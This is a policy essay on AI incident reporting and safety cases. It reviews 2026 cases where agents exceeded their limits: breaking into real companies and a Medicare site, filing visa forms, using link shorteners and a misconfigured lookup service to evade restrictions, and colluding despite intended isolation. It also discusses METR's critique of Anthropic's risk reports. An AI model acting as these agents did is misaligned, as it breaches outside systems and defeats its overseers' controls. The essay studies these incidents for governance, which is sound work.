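The Gemini incidents happened in May, during hacking exercises run by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. Irregular had accidentally left internet access on, and the model got into the systems of three real companies. It stopped once it identified them as real.

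Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July. Google confirmed the incidents on September 18, but only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, as *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out. Anthropic had published three similar incidents on July 30, so faster disclosure was possible.

How serious this delay was depends mainly on when Google told the three companies, which needed to know quickly to secure their systems. Most members of the public could have done little with the news. Google's head of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said that her team had contacted the companies, but the statement Sabin quotes doesn't include the date. If Google contacted them in July, its silence toward the public is a fairly minor failing, but if it waited until September, the case is about as bad as the Medicare one.

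### Anthropic and the government websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior by Claude: exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around restrictions on data access, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House, and wrote that the real-world impact was minimal.

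Two of the cases soon became better known. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a model that couldn't load a practice copy of a visa form submitted 20 incomplete applications on the State Department's live site between May and August. The department processed none of them. In July, another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticized what they called a delay of roughly two months. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so, as with Medicare, detecting the problem sooner would have helped more than sending the email sooner once it was detected.

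Anthropic's reasons for withholding names make sense for a public report, since naming a website with an unrepaired flaw could invite attacks. Those reasons don't apply to the agency that runs the website, which needs every detail. One incident can therefore require several versions of the report, and anyone judging whether a version is complete has to know who it was for.

### The minimum fields

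These cases suggest that a useful incident report needs at least the following:

- the dates on which the event began and ended, the developer discovered it, and each notice went out, with time zones;
- the people and organizations affected, and whom the developer has told, through which channel, and whether they confirmed receipt;
- a plain statement that the developer's own AI system caused the event, so that nobody mistakes the notice for a routine tip;
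- the model, the setting (a product, a test, training or internal use) and the safeguards in operation;
- the task, and the limits that the agent exceeded;
- what the agent reached or changed, and what the developer has ruled out and how;
- the harm so far, and what the recipient should do immediately;
- the cause, any safeguards that failed, and the remedies;
- the evidence that the developer has preserved, and a person to contact;
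- what is still uncertain, when the next update is due, and any corrections to earlier versions.

The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework is meant for AI incidents in any country or industry. Its 29 criteria include the type and severity of the harm, the people affected and details of the AI system. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, proposed a similar set of core components for mandatory reporting, including the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, those affected and the circumstances.

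Both schemes sort harms into standard categories, so they are better suited than the list above to comparing thousands of incidents. But they focus on the event, and much of what went wrong in the Medicare case was in how it was reported. A database entry could describe the June break-in accurately without showing that OpenAI waited four weeks to report it or that its email went to the wrong inbox.

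The example below fills in the fields for the Medicare case with information that later became public. The right-hand column lists what appears to be missing from public sources.

| Field | Entry | Blank |
|---|---|---|
| Model and setting | Experimental OpenAI model for internal use only, in training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of public products | Name and version |
| Task | Find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities | Exact instructions and limits |
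| Time of event | June 19, 2026, around 4–5 a.m. Australian Eastern Standard Time | Exact start and end |
| Discovery | By August 12, in a review of old runs | Day on which staff first saw it |
| Affected party | Services Australia, operator of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service | – |
| Actions | Gained non-public access, ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, wrote files | Which credentials |
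| Ruled out | No evidence of access to individual medical records | How OpenAI checked |
| Notice | Email to a public tip-off inbox on September 10; agency read it on September 11 | Why OpenAI chose that inbox |
| Cause | Model had difficulty finding the data and took unauthorized actions to get it | Why monitoring missed it in June |
| Remedies | More network restrictions and monitoring, and controls to block live internet access | Evidence that they work |
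| Corrections | Email reported no evidence of access to credentials; statement of September 28 listed them | When OpenAI learned this and told the agency |

The missing details matter to different people. Services Australia needs to know which credentials the model retrieved, and it can ask OpenAI directly. Another developer would learn more from knowing why the monitoring failed, but it has no right to demand that information.

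### How fast is fast enough?

OpenAI has since set voluntary deadlines of six and twelve business days for disclosure. Counted from August 12, these would have fallen on August 20 and 28, so meeting even the later one would have brought the Medicare notice forward by almost two weeks. But a company that starts counting only after it finishes investigating can take as long as OpenAI did and still meet the deadlines.

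The White House wants faster reporting. After Anthropic's October disclosures, its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must "immediately disclose" incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. According to Hoefer, the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents to the federal government. Fischer and Presta write that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts. They also find that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition shared by California, New York and Illinois, so California's deadline, the only one of the three in force, has made little difference.

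A day after Michael's appointment, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued voluntary practices for incidents that occur while developers train or evaluate advanced agents. A "super intelligence control incident" occurs when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and this undermines the limits or oversight its operator set up. The definition includes cases that affect nobody outside the company but excludes those caused primarily by an attacker's instructions. A control near miss is an event in which a control incident was imminent or reasonably foreseeable but did not occur.

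This is much broader than the state definition, which mostly requires death, injury or catastrophe. As Hoefer observes, the visa applications look like a control incident although nobody hacked anything, and the Medicare break-in probably qualifies too. The Gemini case is less clear because the model arguably took no uninstructed action. Irregular had instructed it to hack a company, and it attacked the wrong one because of a shared name and an open internet connection. Three companies were broken into, so the case would still count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident, but a developer that reported only control incidents might leave it out.

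The agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause, write an after-action report, and strengthen controls before restarting the system. They also provide channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the government, which should solve the public inbox problem, at least for federal agencies.

Australia's PM&C review recommends that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behavior. *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on November 10 but did not create a reporting duty or set a start date. The government has also announced a new regulator and proposed that developers report incidents to officials (White, *Australia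 rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*). OpenAI and Anthropic both told the parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the AI governance think tank in September 2026, recommends that governments:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
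2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable attribution of agents, so that others can tell whose agent did something;
5. specify what data developers must preserve;
6. try out safe harbor arrangements, which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly;
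7. require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and make sure that the whole industry learns the lessons.

These cases support the second recommendation most strongly, because they all happened in training, testing or internal use, which a law limited to released products would not have covered.

Attribution would have helped Australia, since by Kwon's own account the government might never have found the breach alone. If agents identified themselves to the websites they visit, Services Australia could have searched its logs for them. But an agent that is already getting around restrictions might also drop its identifier, so attribution can't replace the developer's records.

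Those records are useful only if developers keep them long enough, because some incidents are discovered weeks or months later. OpenAI found the Medicare incident up to 54 days after it happened. Anthropic found in August that a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to an outside system in January. A developer that deleted its logs after 30 days would have found neither, and could have truthfully reported that it knew of no incidents. A preservation rule should also specify what to keep, because searching everything is expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data.

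Reporting near misses would be useful mainly for revealing patterns across many runs and companies. It wouldn't always prevent the next incident. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare site had tried and failed earlier that morning to reach non-public data at another Australian health agency. The failed attempt was a warning, but a report due days later couldn't have stopped the break-in. An Irregular spokesperson told Axios that the security issues in the Gemini tests had also led to incidents with other developers' models. A shared report on the first of these incidents might have prevented some of the others.

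Safe harbor is the most delicate of the seven. Hoefer explains that a candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants. A company with good lawyers may therefore report as little as it can. Full immunity would serve victims poorly, and the Australian review calls for meaningful consequences for harmful conduct. A narrower safe harbor could reduce the penalties for what a developer promptly admits while leaving it liable for the harm.

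### Too many reports, and too many mistakes

Broad reporting duties could flood regulators if legislators define a near miss carelessly, much as the U.S. Supreme Court feared that a low bar for materiality would bury shareholders in trivia. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, or just under 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the four serious incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as bad. A duty to report every sign of internet access would have produced millions of reports, compared with a handful under a duty to report unauthorized access to outside systems.

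By early October, OpenAI had also notified more than 100 organizations about incidents involving its agents. An agency with a few specialists could read 100 reports, so the figures are less alarming than they look. Regulators could ask for serious incidents one at a time and near misses in a monthly summary, with counts by type and a few full examples. The link-shortening cases would fit well in such a summary.

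The other objection is that early reports contain errors. Anthropic's July 30 disclosure, which covered three incidents, is an example. The company wanted to publish quickly and relied on an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. The agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found a fourth incident in that set in August, while gathering transcripts for the evaluator METR, and published it on September 9. Nobody seems to have been worse off for learning about the first three incidents in July, and waiting for the fourth would have delayed that news by about six weeks.

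OpenAI waited an extra four weeks in the Medicare case, and its email was still wrong about the credentials. An earlier notice could have been just as wrong, but Services Australia would have started its own investigation in August. Errors do the most damage when the recipient relies on them, so a developer should distinguish what it has checked from what it just hasn't seen. "We have not yet checked whether the agent obtained any passwords" would have been more useful than a finding of no evidence, because the agency would have known to change the passwords.

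## What a safety case must contain

In a safety case, a developer must argue that a serious failure is unlikely. Engineers in other industries have written such arguments for decades. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The method's best-known failure involved a military aircraft.

### The Nimrod safety case

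On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod, with the defense company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

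Charles Haddon-Cave led the official review of the accident, which reported in 2009. His later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), listed what was wrong with the safety case. The safety case's writers left 40% of the risks open or not properly mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. They did not deal with the lack of a fire suppression system in that part of the fuselage, where fuel and hot pipes ran close together. They did not involve anyone who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base, where very few people knew that the safety case existed.

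The review blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's finding that work on the safety case therefore became essentially a "paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise". Those 30 years of flying were evidence of safety, but much of that evidence came from younger aircraft that the RAF used less heavily.

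Haddon-Cave found the same fault in other military safety cases. Their writers set out to show that the equipment was safe instead of asking how it might be unsafe, and he called the results "self-fulfilling prophesies". Auditors made this worse by checking whether people had followed the process rather than whether the argument was good. He still considered safety cases invaluable if people used them to think.

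### Building a small case

Buhl and colleagues' *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. In practice, the objective becomes a top claim, which the writer splits into sub-claims that are easier to check. The arguments explain why the evidence supports each sub-claim and why the sub-claims support the top claim. Assumptions are the statements the writer takes for granted.

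Suppose a developer wants to claim that its chatbot gives no meaningful help to a novice attempting a serious biological attack. Nobody can test that claim until the developer defines its terms. A novice might be someone with no university training in biology, and a serious attack might be one that could kill more than 50 people. "Meaningful" is the hardest term to define. The developer could call help meaningful if it raises a novice's chance of success by more than a stated amount over that of a novice who has only books and a search engine.

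Next, the developer must define what the case covers. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers draw a boundary around the system and specify the conditions in which people will use it. The boundary must be wide enough to include the risks they are responsible for, but not so wide that they have to answer for things they can't control. Here the system is the public chatbot with its biology classifier switched on, in the 12 languages the developer offers. It should also include the accounts of approved researchers who use the model without the classifier, because the developer controls those accounts and a novice might steal one.

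The developer can then divide the top claim into five sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer has found every important way a novice could get dangerous help from the model | Records of a search by biologists, security staff and outsiders | The searchers thought of what a novice would try |
| 2. A novice can't reach the model without the classifier | Attempts by testers to steal accounts and model weights | No employee helps the novice |
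| 3. The classifier blocks nearly all dangerous requests, even from a persistent user | Attacks by testers in all 12 languages | The testers tried as hard as a real attacker would |
| 4. The dangerous answers that get through don't help a novice much | A trial on harmless tasks, in which some novices use the model and others only a search engine | The harmless tasks are a fair substitute |
| 5. The developer would close any new way around the classifier before a novice could make much use of it | Drills and past response times | A real case would be as easy to notice as a drill |

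A novice has to reach the model either with the classifier or without it. Sub-claim 2 rules out access without the classifier, and sub-claims 3 and 4 limit what a novice can get with it. Sub-claim 1 gives some assurance that the others address the right dangers, and sub-claim 5 extends the conclusion beyond the day of testing.

Writers often skip these connecting arguments. Feakins and colleagues criticize a published template that puts test evidence under the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument in between. Even if the test results are excellent, a reader can't tell why they should rule out that risk.

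### Whether the sub-claims establish the claim

One way to check is to assume that every sub-claim is true and look for a way the top claim could still be false. In this case, the chatbot could teach a novice so much ordinary biology over several months that he is no longer a novice. The classifier would be right to allow each lesson, so sub-claim 3 would still be true, and sub-claim 4 covers only dangerous answers. The developer would have to reword sub-claim 4 to cover all the help a novice gets, and run a trial long enough for people to learn.

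The sub-claims also have to be strong enough. If the classifier blocks 99% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. The 99% is then the wrong number to judge the safety case by, because the case depends almost entirely on sub-claim 4.

Small doubts also add up. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of the five sub-claims and the doubts are independent, she should be only about 77% sure that all five are true (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). Depending on how the doubts are related, the figure could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. For a claim about mass murder, 77% is low, but a reviewer who approved the sub-claims one by one might never notice.

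### Searching for hazards

A hazard is a potential source of harm, and sub-claim 1 can be no stronger than the search for hazards behind it. A grid is easier to check than a list of whatever came up in a meeting, because its gaps are visible. If people can use the chatbot in 12 languages, and can reach it by typing, by uploading files or through other companies' software, the grid has 36 cells, and a developer that tested only typed English has filled in one of them. For the chatbot whose filter blocked 99% of dangerous requests in English but only 60% in Portuguese, the grid would have shown a blank where the Portuguese result belonged.

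Finding a hazard isn't enough. The Nimrod's safety case left some risks open, including the fatal one. Safety engineers therefore keep a hazard log, a running list of hazards and the actions taken to control them. Some risk usually remains, and Feakins and colleagues explain that a particular person or organization, the risk owner, must then decide whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. British regulation uses the standard "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the owner stop once the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This standard is hard to apply to the worst AI risks, because if the possible harm is human extinction, it's not obvious that any cost would be disproportionate.

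The search should also start early. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of the decisions its engineers made throughout its design, not because test planes didn't crash. A safety case for the chatbot that begins with tests of the finished model would omit such decisions, including what biological material the developer left out of the training data.

### Recording and answering defeaters

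The result in Portuguese rebuts sub-claim 3. It is a defeater, a fact that weakens or cancels an inference. If the testers had given up after an hour, that would undercut sub-claim 3, because their failure to break the classifier would be much weaker evidence than it seemed. Good engineers always look for such problems, but *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) observes that they often do so only implicitly. Without a written record, nobody else can tell which doubts they considered or how they answered them.

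In eliminative argumentation, the writer lists the reasons a claim might be false, called defeaters, and gains confidence in the claim by eliminating them one at a time. John Goodenough and colleagues proposed reporting the result as a pair of numbers, so that 8|10 means the writer has resolved eight of ten defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that the method doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. A developer can also get a better score by searching less thoroughly. One that lists ten easy defeaters and resolves them all scores 10|10, while a competitor that finds 40 and resolves 36 scores 36|40, although the competitor probably knows much more about its model.

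In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made the search for defeaters part of a broader method. They had seen existing safety cases "floundering" when engineers applied them to machine learning. In their method, the writer builds the positive argument, looks for defeaters to it, and then decides whether the remaining doubts are acceptable.

According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a claim with an open defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. The Portuguese result would therefore leave the whole case for the chatbot unsupported, however well supported the other four sub-claims were. The developer could show that the test was faulty, improve the classifier and test it again, or stop offering the chatbot in Portuguese and narrow the claim. It could also accept the result as a residual doubt.

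A developer could accept every inconvenient fact as a residual doubt and call the safety case complete, so the case must state who accepted each doubt and why. It must also assess the accepted doubts together, because several small ones may add up to a large one.

### Why nobody can show that the list is complete

A reviewer can check whether a developer has answered every defeater on its list, but can't confirm that the list is complete, because there is no master list to compare it with. The developer could claim to have found all the defeaters, but the evidence for that claim, such as a long search by skilled people, would have defeaters of its own. For example, the searchers may all have had the same training and so missed the same problems. More tests don't solve this, because people design tests for the problems they have thought of.

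Two teams searching separately can sometimes estimate how many defeaters they have both missed. Suppose the first team finds 20 and the second finds 15, of which 12 are also on the first team's list. The first team has found 80% of the second team's defeaters. If it has also found about 80% of all defeaters, there are about 25 in total. Together the teams have found 23, so about two remain. If both teams have read the same papers, their lists will probably overlap more than independent searches would, and the estimate will be too low. The estimate also leaves out problems that nobody yet knows enough to look for.

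The developer can still plan for surprises by stating what would void the case. For the chatbot, this might be a new version of the model, a new language, access to new tools, a published way around the classifier, or a monthly test in which the classifier blocks less than 95% of dangerous requests in any language. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers of the most capable models to name such conditions in their reports to the AI Office.

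Changes elsewhere also affect a safety case, and a competitor's release can strengthen it while making the world more dangerous. If the competitor's model answers dangerous questions freely, the developer can more easily argue that its own chatbot adds little to what a novice could find anyway. The developer could prevent this by always comparing its chatbot with what a novice could find at the date of the original case.

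### The first safety cases for AI

Two 2024 papers, one by Buhl and colleagues and one by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, introduced safety cases to frontier AI. Clymer and colleagues focused on catastrophes that would cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research program in 2024 and began to publish templates. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) provides one for an inability argument about hacking, in which the developer argues that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. Another Institute paper sketched a control argument, in which the developer argues that the safeguards would hold even if the model tried to get around them. A developer could hardly use the inability template today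 for a model like those that broke into Hugging Face. As models become more capable, safety cases have to rely more on safeguards and on evidence about how a model behaves when it is able to do harm.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, think that AI researchers borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. They mainly object that most of this work is about the decision to release a finished model. They sketch an alternative that uses evidence from development, release and the period afterward to address two dangers, that a model helps with weapons and that it deceives its developer. This wider scope seems right, and the incidents of 2026 support it, because agents attacked Hugging Face and the Medicare site before anyone had decided to release them.

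### OpenAI's requirement

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, extends the idea to training. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behavior that is hard to predict. Its early guidelines for these cases cover technical safeguards, operational practices, and investigations of misalignment incidents. Including the investigations is unusual and useful because it makes a developer's own failures part of the evidence.

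In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's checks between stages. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the review covers the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. A safety case for such a model would have to change from stage to stage, because OpenAI relies on different protections at each.

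| Stage | Who uses the model, and where | Main protections | Evidence OpenAI describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Containment and monitoring | Continual attempts by its strongest models to break out |
| Internal use | Staff, with access to the internet, Slack and source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easy the model is to monitor |
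| Release | The public | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation | Further safety tests, outside testing of the most capable models, and a review of alerts from internal use |

An incident on September 20 shows how a defeater can appear in such a case. OpenAI had cut its training environment off from the internet, but an agent sent questions to an outside chatbot through a badly configured service that looks up internet addresses. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run after two and a half hours. The incident showed that the claim that the environment was isolated was false. Monitoring did catch the breach, as claimed, but this was not sufficient because the agent kept running. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent barriers.

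A model's output can now be stopped within 35 seconds of an order. A safety case shouldn't rest on that figure alone, because it excludes the time needed to detect a problem and give the order. If detection still took 15 minutes, an agent could keep acting for more than 15 minutes even if the order were automatic and instant.

OpenAI's general argument is that if one layer of protection fails, another should prevent or limit the harm. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail independently. If two layers each fail once in 100 attempts, both would fail on the same attempt once in 10,000 if they were independent, but as often as once in 100 if the same weakness defeated both. A safety case that relies on the number of layers therefore needs evidence that they don't share weaknesses.

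Long doubts that safety engineering can simply be applied to very capable AI, because anyone who tries soon runs into unsolved scientific problems. The Hugging Face incident gives his argument some support. OpenAI had meant its agents to work separately, but they found a way to exchange messages and worked together, so a safety case for one isolated agent would no longer have matched the system. Still, a developer has to decide whether to continue training even without a good theory of intelligence, and writing out the argument at least reveals where the theory is missing.

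### Confirmation bias and the counter-case

The most serious objection to safety cases is that they encourage people to argue for what they already want to believe. The developer has usually spent a lot of money on the model, starts from the claim that it is safe, and looks for evidence that fits. Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development. That is a fair answer if the developer starts the case when designing the model, but not if a team writes it in the last two weeks before launch.

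Diagrams can make the bias worse. Many safety engineers draw their arguments as charts, with the main claim at the top and the evidence below. Haddon-Cave had seen charts several yards long and warned that their complexity gives "false comfort".

One remedy is independent review. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16, 2026) announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, all weak points in the outside analysis in August. Independence alone is not enough, since the Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser. Reviewers help only if they examine the argument itself, they can talk to the people who work with the system, and somebody has to respond to their objections.

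The other remedy is a written counter-case, in which someone argues as strongly as possible that the system is *not* safe. Bloomfield and Rushby's method provides for this, and *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) recommends counter-cases to reduce confirmation bias. For the chatbot, the top claim would be that the model *does* give a novice meaningful help. The writer would begin with the Portuguese result, the months of permitted biology lessons and the 63% chance of getting an answer through, then look for further evidence that the first team had no incentive to look for.

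Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", to remind people that they were managing risk and not assuming safety. Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers read a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. This is a reason to be careful with the name, but only a weak argument against having both documents. A new title wouldn't have saved the Nimrod if the same people had written the same pages, but a second team assigned to explain how the aircraft might catch fire would have had good reason to ask why the fuel ran so close to the hot pipes.

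A developer could also treat the counter-case as a formality, by giving the job to a junior employee with three days and no access to the test logs. The writer needs the same evidence as the team that wrote the safety case, enough time, and a manager who has no stake in the launch. Whoever approves the model should then answer the counter-case in writing, point by point, so that a later investigator can see which objections the company knew about and why it went ahead.

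## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are fairly close to a written exchange between a developer and its critic. METR lists its objections, rates how serious each is, and records which it expects Anthropic to fix. In 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated AI research twice, and the second time it could compare what Anthropic told the public with what the company had written in private.

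### What METR could see

Anthropic publishes risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing catastrophic risk. The first under the current version of the policy came out in February 2026, and Anthropic planned to publish one every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which covers one model at its release, a risk report covers the whole company, including models that only its staff can use, and covers security and other safeguards as well as what the models can do.

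The February report covered four dangers: sabotage by AI models, automated research and development (R&D), the production of known chemical or biological weapons, and the production of new ones. For each, Anthropic assessed the risk that its own models add and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Its best guess was that automated R&D is the danger most likely to transform the world. If AI could do nearly all the work of advancing AI or weapons, whoever controlled it might gain power very quickly, or nobody might control it.

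METR's access has varied a lot from one review to the next.

| Review published | Subject | What METR had |
|---|---|---|
| October 28, 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (a pilot) | Unredacted report, Anthropic's internal critique of it, written answers, staff interviews |
| March 12, 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other material |
| May 8, 2026 | Automated R&D, February report | Unpublished supplement, answers to questions, the text of five redacted passages |
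| October 20, 2026 | Misalignment, August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report, and nothing else |
| November 5, 2026 | Automated R&D, August report | Private version of the report, internal data, staff interviews |

Anthropic's power over what METR could publish also changed. METR disclosed in its May review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that Anthropic could veto publication. METR hoped to limit this power to redactions in future. Anthropic still had a veto in October, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic redacted nothing from either review. For the November review, METR describes only a right to redact non-public information, and METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had used that right.

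### The February argument

Anthropic's case on automated R&D took up about five pages of a report of more than 100. Its most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not fully automate AI research and was not very close to doing so. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for other fields because it understood AI research best. It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D was very low.

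Tests did little to support the first step. On one internal set of research tasks, the model scored at or near the maximum on most of them. On another it scored 0.613, above the 0.6 cutoff below which Anthropic had said it could rule out that a model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether, with improvements to the software around it, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

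METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Much of its criticism concerned the survey. The lowest available answer to the crucial question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have picked the same answer, so even 16 identical answers couldn't show that the chance was very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

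Five of the 16 respondents had also given a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been forecasting something different or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. But if a company rechecks only the alarming answers, as Anthropic did, any mistakes it corrects will make the model look safer.

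The survey's wording may have pushed people the same way. Its opening line described it as one of Anthropic's main inputs for "ruling out or in" a higher risk level, and the table with the crucial question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR's own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity also made it doubt that staff could judge such things accurately.

METR also found two steps missing from the argument. The first was a reason to think that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably true, but Anthropic had offered no evidence for it, such as a comparison of models with experts in each field.

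The second gap was more serious. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry cover models that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. Anthropic concluded in the report that its models fell short of this standard, but it argued only that its model couldn't *fully* automate research. If AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analyzed all the results while people only chose the direction, research would not be fully automated, but it could still go dangerously fast. The survey did include a figure relevant to acceleration, the median employee's estimate that the model doubled productivity.

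Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. The later evidence was a good reason for confidence in May, but Anthropic didn't have it when it published its conclusion in February.

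### What Anthropic changed

METR shared a list of its disagreements with Anthropic in March and a draft review in April. It then wrote two versions of the review, one of the report as it stood and one that allowed for the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

There were two such changes. The first concerned the claim about "none of the participants", which was inaccurate because one of the five employees Anthropic followed up with never directly answered the question, as Anthropic had told METR privately. According to METR, 15 people thought after the follow-up that the chance was below 50%, and one had not answered. The second concerned the word "modest". The survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the software around the model, but Anthropic left the word out of the report, which made it sound as if the staff had ruled out more than they had.

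METR advises people to read the original version of the review, which includes both problems. This is sensible because the expected changes would make the report more accurate but wouldn't make its argument much stronger. Even if the report describes it correctly, a survey whose lowest answer is "below 50%" can't establish that a risk is very low.

Anthropic made a larger change when it revised its policy in July. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the new threshold as two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that this is due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. The new threshold addresses METR's point about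 acceleration short of full automation, whether or not METR's review prompted it, but it also makes the choice of a twofold speedup very important.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next risk report in August, covering its models as of July 15. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) gives the same account and adds that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's products and systems.

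The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but had added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to Brinsa, METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

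| | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|
| Public report, August | Significant, but not yet a factor of 2 |
| Private report, August | Just below 2, probably an overestimate, but plausibly above 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private figures | 1.97, on one indicator |

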